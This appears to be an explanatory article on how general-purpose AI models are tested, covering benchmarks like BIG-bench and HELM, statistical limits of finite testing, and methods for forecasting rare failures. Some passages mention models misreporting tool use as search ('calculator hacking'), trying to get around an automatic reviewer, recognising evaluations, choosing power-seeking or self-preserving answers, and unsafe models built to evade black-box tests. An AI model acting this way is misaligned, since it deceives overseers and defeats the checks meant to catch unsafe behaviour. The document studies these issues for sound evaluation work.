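# How to test general-purpose AI models across many capabilities and safety properties

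## Why a general-purpose model cannot be tested on everything

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out how an AI system behaves, so that people can decide whether and how to use it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines it as both measuring and anticipating behaviour. Anticipation matters because an evaluator observes a system on some inputs to predict how it will act on others. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, and buyers evaluate them before adopting them. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's AI Act also obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to run standardised evaluations, including adversarial tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

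Most general-purpose models are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images or sound) and produce text. The same model can translate a contract, debug a program, tutor a child or draft a fraudulent email. A decision to release the model applies to all its possible uses, even though nobody can test them all.

### From a prompt to a score

The smallest unit of an evaluation is an item: one question, prompt or scenario that an evaluator gives to the subject model, the model under test. For example, a test file might store the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" with the reference answer "1869". *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a slimmed-down test suite from Stanford, runs such an item in a typical way. The software places five solved examples before the question to show the model the expected form of answer, and sends the whole text to the model.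 It then compares the model's reply with the reference answer and produces a numerical score.

The method of comparing a reply with the reference answer can change the score a good deal. If the reference is "1869", the replies "1869" and "It opened in 1869" are both correct, but exact match gives the first 1 and the second 0. F1, a softer measure, counts shared words. One of the four words in the longer reply appears in the reference (a precision of 1/4), and the reply contains the whole reference (a recall of 1), so it scores 2 × (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 0.4. Liang and colleagues found that models that gave wordy answers lost marks even after the team added explicit format instructions to the prompts, and they attributed GPT-4 Turbo's ranking below the older GPT-4 to weaker instruction-following. They defend the strict scoring because a program reading the answer would also need the right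 format. Still, a low score on history questions may partly reflect a model's tendency to answer in full sentences.

Evaluators average a model's results over many items to get a score for one test, and often combine several tests into a single figure. HELM Lite, for example, uses the mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against the other models, averaged over the tests. A model's mean win rate rises when somebody adds a weak competitor, even though the model has not changed.

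The items represent a task family, the whole set of tasks that a claim about the model covers. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives a notation for this, using maze-solving as an example. A task M has parameters x₁, …, xₙ, such as the maze's width and height, the layout of its walls and the position of the goal. Each setting of the parameters gives one instance, μ = M(x₁, …, xₙ). A system π produces a response R(π, μ), which can be one number or several, for instance one for success and one for safety. The same system may respond differently on a second attempt, so the evaluator estimates the expected value ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]. A test estimates ψ for only a handful of mazes, and the average depends on which mazes the evaluator drew, but the evaluator usually wants to know how the system would do on the rest.

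A capability is what a model can do when an evaluator prompts and equips it properly, and a test score is only evidence about it. A system that solves 80% of the mazes in a test may be good at mazes, or the mazes may have been trivial. Burden prefers to report something like the largest maze the system solves reliably, which stays true on a harder test. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way when nothing forces it to. For example, a model may have the capability to write a convincing lie on request, but its propensity to lie is how often it does so when a user asks an ordinary question. Evaluators often need evidence of both capabilities and propensities to establish a safety property, which is a claim about harmful behaviour such as "this model refuses dangerous requests".

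Elicitation is the prompting, tools or extra training that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. It is not always clear whether elicitation has revealed an ability or taught a new one. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that can add, and that will multiply if a long prompt explains and demonstrates multiplication by repeated addition. The difference is important to a scientist but less so to someone deciding whether to release the model, because any user with the same prompt will get it to multiply either way.

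Coverage is the share of relevant tasks, harms and conditions for which an evaluation programme provides evidence. It is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model might do.

### How breadth multiplies the work

Evaluators of older machine-learning systems could list everything, or nearly everything, they needed to test. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, compare today's models with an algorithm that detects one rare disease. Its evaluators know which patients it will see and which two errors matter, missed cases and false alarms, so they can choose suitable metrics. A broad benchmark for a language model is not tied to a single, well-defined task. One question may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning, so a higher score doesn't show which of these has improved.

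Uses also combine. Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin, which a user can request from a model whose makers tested mathematics, verse and Latin separately. And the conditions around a task change the result. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, found that details of the prompt could move the accuracy of one model on one test from 30% to 80%. Jo and Wilson write the score on item i as

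φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's underlying level on that item, s the shift due to the wording, r the shift due to settings such as the randomness of sampling, g the shift due to context such as a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives the model), and ε random noise. Running the same item a hundred times averages out ε and leaves the other shifts where they were. Nor do the conditions stay put after the tests are over. The funder Open Philanthropy, in a 2025 call for evaluation research, listed as an open question what kinds of improvement in prompting, tools and fine-tuning should oblige evaluators to test an already released model again.

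Each thing that can vary is a dimension, and the number of samples needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Burden uses the established name for this, the curse of dimensionality. With k settings on each of d dimensions, there are kᵈ combinations. Suppose an evaluator cares about 50 topics, 20 languages, 10 ways of wording a request, 5 sets of tools, 5 lengths of conversation and 4 kinds of user. Asking just one question in each condition would take 50 × 20 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 1,000,000 questions. Adding one more dimension with ten settings would raise that to ten million.

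If the dimensions did not interact, so that each shifted the score by a fixed amount regardless of the others, about 90 well-chosen conditions would be enough to estimate all the shifts in this example. How far this holds is an empirical question, and the evidence from language models is discouraging. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100. A tester who relied on experience with people would not think to vary how common the answer is. Testing for safety is harder still, because a bad result in one condition can matter more than a good average, and Burden points out that nobody can know beforehand whether an untested condition will yield an unsafe response.

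Reuel and colleagues calculated how many inputs an exhaustive test would have to cover. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens, more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish that no user would type, so the figure overstates how many inputs ordinary capability testing needs to cover. The overstatement is smaller for safety testing, because attackers run automated searches for any input that makes the model fail.

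### BIG-bench and HELM

In 2022 two groups responded to the breadth of models' abilities with very large tests. The first test was BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark. Existing tests were quickly becoming too easy. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) recounts that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tasks, less than 18 months after its release. The organisers of BIG-bench therefore let anyone submit a task and reviewed the submissions against ten criteria. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022) reports a total of 204 tasks. Many were lists of inputs and target answers, while others were small Python programs that queried the model. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* gives examples such as finding the winning move in a chess position, guessing a film from a row of emojis and playing a part in a mock trial.

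When BIG-Bench launched, no model beat the best human on any task, though some beat the average human. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, the best model scored about 76%, the average person 61% and the best person 100%. Researchers soon cut the collection down to 23 tasks, called BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the filters they used. Each task needed at least 103 examples, no more than three subtasks, a human score for comparison, and answers that software could mark by multiple choice or exact match. It also had to be one on which no model had yet beaten the average human. Only this last filter concerns difficulty, and the others select for convenience, so a score on the 23 tasks is a poor guide to performance on the 180 or so left out. Within a few years leading models had near-perfect scores on many of the hard tasks, and researchers replaced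 them with a harder set, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, on which a model in Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family now scores 74.4%.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), released by Stanford later the same year, addressed a different problem, the lack of common tests across models. Liang and colleagues reviewed earlier papers and found that, on average, a model had results on only 17.9% of the scenarios the team considered central. The original papers on two prominent models, T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common. The team chose 16 core scenarios, each a combination of task, domain and language, and 7 kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They covered 98 of the 112 scenario-metric pairs (87.5%), added 26 specialised scenarios, and tested 30 models under the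 same conditions.

That took 4,939 runs, 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. The queries average roughly 580,000 per model, fewer than the million conditions in the invented grid above. The 87.5% also refers only to HELM's own grid, whose scenarios were all in English. Liang and colleagues wrote that considering every scenario and every metric was impossible, and devoted a section of their paper to what was missing.

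Within about a year, the team had decided that the original HELM was too heavy and had built HELM Lite. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM went into maintenance on 1 June 2026. Volunteers maintain the software, and the public leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. The policy warns that some tests may stop working as companies change their interfaces or retire their models. A large test suite needs upkeep long after its launch, even if nobody adds items to it.

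### Anwar and colleagues' statement of the problem

Anwar and colleagues (2024) describe what such collections leave unsolved. Most evaluations test a single domain, such as mathematics, medical knowledge or coding. Abilities without a benchmark go unmeasured, and there are too many domains and combinations of domains to test one by one. Anwar and colleagues therefore ask how a practitioner with few resources can choose a small number of evaluations that efficiently reveal a model's general abilities. They also ask how to find the evaluations that best distinguish two given models. These two aims can conflict, because a test that both models pass easily cannot rank them but may still be good evidence of what each can do.

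Researchers have suggested that evaluators could generate tests that combine skills in new ways, or compare results across the many existing models to learn which tests are most informative. Evaluators could also build taxonomies of abilities based on theory, as psychologists have done for people, or look inside models for mechanisms that serve many tasks at once.

Reuel and colleagues also pose the harder question of how to prove that a model lacks an ability without testing it on every possible input. One success shows that the ability exists in some form, but a failure can have several causes. The model may lack the ability, it may have misunderstood the task, or its safety training may be suppressing an ability that another prompt or a little fine-tuning would bring back. Reuel and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm.

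One remedy is to make narrower claims. Anwar and colleagues propose writing a capability as f|_A ≈ g, where model f behaves like the ideal function g on a stated set of inputs A. An evaluator can then defend a claim such as "the model did not find the software flaw in these programs, with these tools, given this much time". A regulator would prefer the broader claim that the model cannot find such flaws at all, but supporting it requires statistics and an argument about how similar the untested cases are to the tested ones.

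### What a programme has to decide

HELM Lite, a reduced version of HELM, is a convenient example of the choices involved because its documentation records what was given up and why. The first choice is which possible tests to list. BIG-bench drew its tasks from contributors' submissions. HELM described the space of scenarios and metrics before selecting from it. This approach is slower and depends on a view of what matters, but it allowed HELM to identify what it left untested.

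Evaluators must then decide how much to sample. HELM Lite takes at most 1,000 items per scenario, 5 of the 57 subjects in MMLU (a large collection of exam questions) and 5 of the 162 tasks in LegalBench. It uses one random set of solved examples, whereas HELM used three. Liang and colleagues accepted noisier individual results and hoped the totals would stay stable.

A testing programme can infer some results instead of measuring them. HELM reran its test items with typing errors and changes of dialect to test robustness and fairness. HELM Lite dropped those reruns because the scores had closely tracked accuracy. That is reasonable for ranking models, but leaving the reruns out of HELM would have hidden one of its more alarming results, in which a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories when testers altered the text.

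Many tests consist of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, partly because software can mark them cheaply. Responses to open-ended instructions need a human grader or a second language model. HELM Lite did not test open-ended instructions and referred readers to a sister project that uses a model as the grader. The search for failures cannot yet be fully automated either. Reuel and colleagues describe automated attack methods as expensive, crude and dependent on guidance from engineers.

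Test suites often leave out capabilities and safety properties for practical reasons. HELM Lite omitted a search-engine test because it was too expensive to run, and calibration because many newer models no longer provided their probabilities. It left safety to a separate benchmark that its team was developing with MLCommons, an industry group. These reasons are reasonable, but they are unrelated to how much harm an untested behaviour could cause.

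## What a limited number of tests can establish

The number of test items an evaluator needs depends heavily on the claim. A few hundred are enough to estimate a model's average score on questions from one stable source to within five percentage points, but no practical number can show that the model never makes a mistake. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves several results about which claims finite testing can support and how much testing those claims require.

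### Capabilities as summaries of a task family

Wu and colleagues treat evaluation as statistical inference. They define a task t by a distribution Qₜ, which gives the frequency of each item, and a scoring rule φₜ. The evaluator draws an item I from Qₜ, the model produces an output O, and the rule assigns a score L = φₜ(I, O), for instance 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The task's risk, μₜ, is the average of L over the whole distribution Qₜ and over the model's own randomness.

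A capability is then any summary of these scores over the whole task family T, such as the list of all the risks or only the highest one. For addition, every pair of numbers (a, b) is a separate task with a single item, and "this model can add" is a claim about all the pairs. This definition is broader than the word's usual meaning, because a model's rate of refusing dangerous requests would also count as a capability.

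An evaluation estimates a capability from a finite number of queries. Wu and colleagues require the estimate to be within a margin of error ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever model is under test. They also assume that the evaluator knows the task family exactly, which makes their problem easier than testing a general-purpose model.

### The price of unrelated environments

A model can do well on average and still do badly for one group of users. Wu and colleagues therefore consider m environments, each a distribution of test items, such as questions from hospital pharmacists or questions from German tax advisers. The evaluator wants to know the model's error rate in every environment to within ε.

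If the environments have nothing in common, this takes on the order of m/ε² queries. The proof constructs a model that is as awkward to evaluate as possible:

1. Each environment contains a single question that appears in no other environment, and the model answers it at random.
2. For each environment, a coin toss decides in advance whether the model's error rate is 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, that means 60% or 40%.
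3. An estimate within ε of the truth has to reveal which of the two it is, because 55–65% and 35–45% do not overlap.
4. After k queries, the observed error rate typically differs from the true one by about 0.5/√k. For this to be smaller than the gap between the two rates, k has to be on the order of 1/ε².
5. The coin tosses are independent, so queries in one environment provide no information about another. If the evaluator makes n queries in total, at least one environment receives no more than n/m of them on average. Hence n/m must be on the order of 1/ε², and n on the order of m/ε².

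This limit still applies if testers choose each query based on earlier answers, or if they want only the error rate in the worst environment, since any environment might be the worst.

Testing each environment separately comes close to this minimum. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that an average of k independent scores between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by more than ε. That chance is at most 2exp(−2kε²). To keep the total chance of a miss in any environment below δ, the evaluator allows each one a share of δ/m, which gives

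k = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating scores in 1,000 environments to within 0.05, with at most a 5% chance that one or more estimates fall outside that margin, requires k = ln(40,000)/0.005, or about 2,100 items per environment and 2.1 million in all. A single environment would need only 738. The larger number is needed because all 1,000 estimates must be within the margin at once, and a 5% chance of error in each could leave about 50 outside it. By the same formula, HELM Lite's limit of 1,000 items per scenario is enough to estimate one scenario's score to within about 4 points.

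### How overlap reduces the cost

Real environments usually share some items. Pharmacists and nurses both ask about doses, so one answer can count towards both estimates. Wu and colleagues use this overlap by drawing every item from one pool, with distribution q, and then reweighting the scores.

Suppose an item z has probability pᵢ(z) in environment i and q(z) in the pool. To estimate the error rate for environment i, the evaluator multiplies the model's score on z by pᵢ(z)/q(z). An item three times as common among pharmacists as in the pool therefore counts three times for pharmacists, and an item they never ask counts zero. This method, called importance weighting, uses a single set of model outputs to produce estimates that are correct on average for every environment.

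The drawback is noise. If an item is common in one environment but very rare in the pool, a single answer can carry an enormous weight. Wu and colleagues measure the problem with the χ² divergence, the average squared distance of the weights from 1:

χ²(pᵢ‖q) = E_q[(pᵢ/q − 1)²].

The χ²-radius V is what remains for the worst-served environment after the evaluator has chosen the best possible pool. It is 0 if all the environments are identical and m − 1 if no two of them share an item. To stop a few heavily weighted items from spoiling an estimate, the evaluator splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The number of queries is then on the order of

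(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε².

The number of environments now appears only inside the logarithm. With V = 4 and the other values as before, the formula gives 5 × ln(20,000)/0.0025, or about 20,000 queries instead of 2.1 million. V would be 4, for example, if each environment were a random-looking fifth of the pool, so that each item belonged to about 200 of the 1,000 environments.

The figure of 20,000 is correct only up to a constant factor, which can be large. With the block sizes used in the proof, the evaluator needs 24 blocks of 16,000 items, or 384,000 queries, which is still less than a fifth of the number needed for separate testing. In the simple case where every environment makes up a fifth of the pool, the evaluator can average the items that belong to each environment and needs only about 12,000 queries.

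Wu and colleagues also prove that the logarithm is necessary. Even when V is at most 1, some families of m environments require on the order of log(m)/ε² queries. Their proof that the dependence on V is also necessary covers only evaluators whose pool does not badly underrepresent items that matter in some environment. Whether a cleverer procedure could do better remains open.

The harder requirement in practice is knowing the weights, because an evaluator rarely knows how much more often pharmacists ask a particular question than other users do. The saving in queries also depends on shared items, not shared skills, so two environments that both require multiplication but share no prompts do not overlap by this measure. Methods such as item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, instead save queries by assuming that different items draw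 on the same ability.

### Claims that allow no exceptions

Some claims are that a model always follows a rule, such as adding correctly or never revealing a password. A single exception makes such a claim false, however well the model does on average. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, generally cannot determine whether such a claim is true.

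The argument compares two models on 2ⁿ possible inputs. One model is always right, and the other is wrong only on a block of W consecutive inputs at a random position. An evaluator who makes T queries has at most a TW/2ⁿ chance of hitting the block. If this chance is at most 1/4, then at least three times out of four the two models give identical answers to every query, and the evaluator can only guess which one is under test.

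A model that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. An evaluator who tries a billion of them will probably miss a block of 4.6 billion inputs that the model gets wrong. The faulty model can be simple, because it needs only two extra comparisons to check whether an input lies in the block. So even a guarantee that the model is a small program would not help the evaluator. The theorem covers programs written as Boolean circuits, and Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks.

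Those 4.6 billion errors make up only one in every four billion inputs, so a user who picks numbers at random would almost never meet one. A billion random tests would be excellent evidence that the average error rate is tiny. The theorem matters when someone is looking for the errors, or when real use concentrates on them. It concerns the worst possible model, and is no evidence that any actual model has its errors arranged this way.

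To get a guarantee, the evaluator needs some reason to think that tests would find a model's errors if it had any. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in a fixed selection of input bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, 20 random tests will expose a wrong one with a probability of more than 99.9999%. Nobody has found a comparable property for the behaviour of language models.

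Language models' errors show some regularity. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. In one, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Two other models' errors were similarly concentrated in particular versions of other problems.

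Kim and colleagues used this clustering to measure very low error rates. Their program samples evenly at first, then shifts towards the values that appear in errors and corrects for the shift with the same kind of weights as before. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than sampling evenly throughout. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But the program has to find some errors before it can shift towards them, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that yielded too few. The method reduces the number of runs needed to measure how often known kinds of failure occur, but it cannot show that no other kinds exist.

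Looking inside the model is another possible source of structure. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models that behave differently in a context that tests rarely reach. If the expected number of tests that reach it is around one or less, no black-box method can estimate the risk reliably. The paper also uses cryptographic functions to construct unsafe models that an evaluator with realistic computing power cannot tell from safe ones without a secret key. Probes of a model's internal state can avoid these barriers if the state reveals the difference. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also argues for methods that estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without first finding an input that causes it.

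### What zero failures mean

Many safety evaluations end with no failures at all. If a model's true failure rate is p and the evaluator runs n independent tests, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. For a model that handles 100 million queries a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests do not rule out 100,000. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 300 million tests without a failure.

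Published tests often find no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study of scheming in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini did not misgrade anything in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, it could still misgrade in about one run in a thousand. The paper also mentions the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a share of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. Readers need the number of samples to turn a figure like that into an upper limit.

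When two models both show zero failures, an evaluator also cannot tell which one fails less often. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned version would typically fail in 2,000 runs, so an evaluator could not tell whether the training had worked. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

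The formula assumes the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 items are 30 scenarios, each in 100 wordings, and the model either passes every wording of a scenario or fails every one. Then there are only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator draws tests from the same distribution as the queries the model will later receive. If 1% of real conversations are very long and the model fails in 5% of those, it would fail in 50,000 of every 100 million conversations. If every test is short, no number of tests would reveal these failures, because running more would only narrow the margin of error on the failure rate for short conversations.

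OpenAI has checked how closely it can make tests resemble use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and replaced its last reply with one from a new model. They used the new replies to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then checked the forecasts against real traffic after the release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Tests can also fail to resemble use when the model recognises them as tests, which is known as evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, about the same as for real traffic (5.4%), but it recognised traditional test sets almost every time.

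Some of the forecasts were much worse. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attributed the large errors mostly to differences between the simulated and real software environments, and less to changes in what users asked. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, although they did better in most of the categories where rates changed substantially. OpenAI adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a behaviour could occur almost 500 times a day and still be too rare to measure.

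### Forecasting failures from the riskiest queries

A single pass or fail doesn't show how often a model would fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might refuse it a million times in a row, or comply once in every fifty attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that have not yet occurred. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and then examines how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

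Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the highest value is a rough estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth highest is a rough estimate of Q(100). Based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, Jones and colleagues expect −log Q(n) to follow a power law for large n. This means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten.

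Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. Multiplying by 2/3 again gives 2.67, so Q(10,000) should be about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%. Multiplying once more gives 1.78, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues use ten points instead of two. They convert each probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of queries above each one, and then extend the line.

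The same line can be used to forecast three quantities: the elicitation probability of the riskiest query, the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance that at least one of n replies is bad, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). This last chance can be high even if no query is very risky. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply.

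In the main experiment, a model without safety training wrote up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

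Forecasts of how many queries would cross a threshold were more accurate, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The predicted highest probability of such an answer differed from the actual one by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one.

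These results cover at most three orders of magnitude between test and deployment, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be six. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but they could not check without generating a billion queries. Most of the forecasts also concern the probability of one specific sentence, such as a particular way of saying how to make chlorine gas. That probability is quick to calculate, but it leaves out every other sentence with the same meaning. A smaller experiment used repeated sampling and counted any reply that contained a telling keyword. Its forecasts of whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

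The forecasts depend on ten data points, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and that users do not change their approach after seeing the model's replies, as a determined attacker would. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyzes the method mathematically and finds that it usually overestimates risk, which is the safer error. It can underestimate risk when the sample misses a rare group of queries on which the model often fails. If such a group accounts for one query in 50,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing none of it, and the line through the ten highest scores is then fitted only to ordinary queries. Extrapolation therefore does not solve the problem of the hidden block of addition errors.

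### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of replies per query. Several groups have since found methods that need less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues first show that small probabilities matter. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

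To estimate the probabilities efficiently, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful reply by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A reply that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weights work as they do in the theorem about shared environments, but apply to replies instead of items. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

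Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful reply more likely. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a roughly one in a million chance of replying harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for a rephrased version that used "beliefs" and "most potently". An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a whole topic. Using 30% of the rephrased requests, Angell and colleagues could predict the worst cases among the other 70%, though this is a much shorter extrapolation than Jones and colleagues attempted. The results also depend on the judge model that labels replies as harmful, which can make mistakes.

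Other methods start from the difference between two versions of a model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model's token probabilities with those of a less safe variant, measure the failure rate at several blends and extrapolate back. Reichherzer and colleagues need only one such measurement. Let M be the model before safety training, N the model after it, and d the difference between their log-probabilities for the next token. They sample from a family of models

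log p_α = log p_M + αd − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, 0 gives the original, and positive values push further in the unsafe direction.

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 samples failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12%. Reichherzer and colleagues use the token probabilities of those 124 failures to estimate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then extend a straight line back to the safety-trained model at α = −1. If the slope were 1.7, that model's failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−1.7 × 5.5), or about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 such estimates, each using at most about 1,000 labelled samples, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The calculation relies on the slope staying roughly constant over the whole distance, and it applies to one specified failure on given prompts.

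All three methods require access to a model's weights or its full token probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, if 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one and 10% of those an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long reply is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the program generates variations of the prompts that passed, so it doesn't have to wait for the rare event to occur by chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a similar technique from particle physics and suggests that its estimates could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

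Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies. They generated prompts from random numbers, using a geometric rule to choose tokens, so that they could work with exact probabilities. Different versions of the rule gave substantially different failure rates for the same model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, and warn against reading them as the rates users would experience.

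## Lists of capabilities, tasks and harms as a plan for testing

Sampling requires a set of tasks to draw from. Wu and colleagues could assume a known task family, but evaluators of a general-purpose model have to construct one. They begin with a taxonomy, a list that divides a large subject into categories, and write or collect test items for each category. Behaviour outside these categories is unlikely to appear in the results.

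A user might paste in a letter from the Polish tax office and ask a model to explain it and draft a reply. This request belongs under reading comprehension, writing and arithmetic in a list of mental abilities, under tax preparer in a list of occupations, and under unqualified financial advice in a list of harms. A list drawn from real conversations might have a category for help with official letters. All four descriptions are correct, but they lead to different tests. An evaluator working from abilities might check whether the model adds up the sums in the letter correctly, while one working from harms would check whether it advises the user to see an accountant.

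### Mental abilities

Psychologists have long classified human abilities, partly to match people to jobs. The psychologist Edwin Fleishman developed a taxonomy of the abilities that tasks demand. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, uses a version with 52 abilities, of which 21 are cognitive, such as deductive reasoning, and 31 are physical, sensory or motor, such as stamina and night vision. Raters use a numbered scale, with everyday tasks as reference points, to judge how much of each ability a task requires. Together, the ratings form the task's demand profile.

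Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model from test scores instead, using factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model puts general ability at the top, about ten broad abilities such as working memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes ten areas from this model, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and makes each worth a tenth of an AI system's total score. Another framework, ADeLe, rates test items on 18 scales.

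Such a list could reduce the testing needed. If ten abilities explained success on thousands of tasks, an evaluator could measure those ten and predict results on the tasks. But the categories come from differences between people. Factor analysis cannot find a skill that nearly every adult has, because people's scores on it don't differ. Counting is one such skill, and GPT-4 had trouble with it when the answer was an uncommon number. A tester working from a list of human abilities would have no reason to look for this weakness. Such a list also covers only capabilities. It may include persuasion, but not how often a model manipulates people without being asked.

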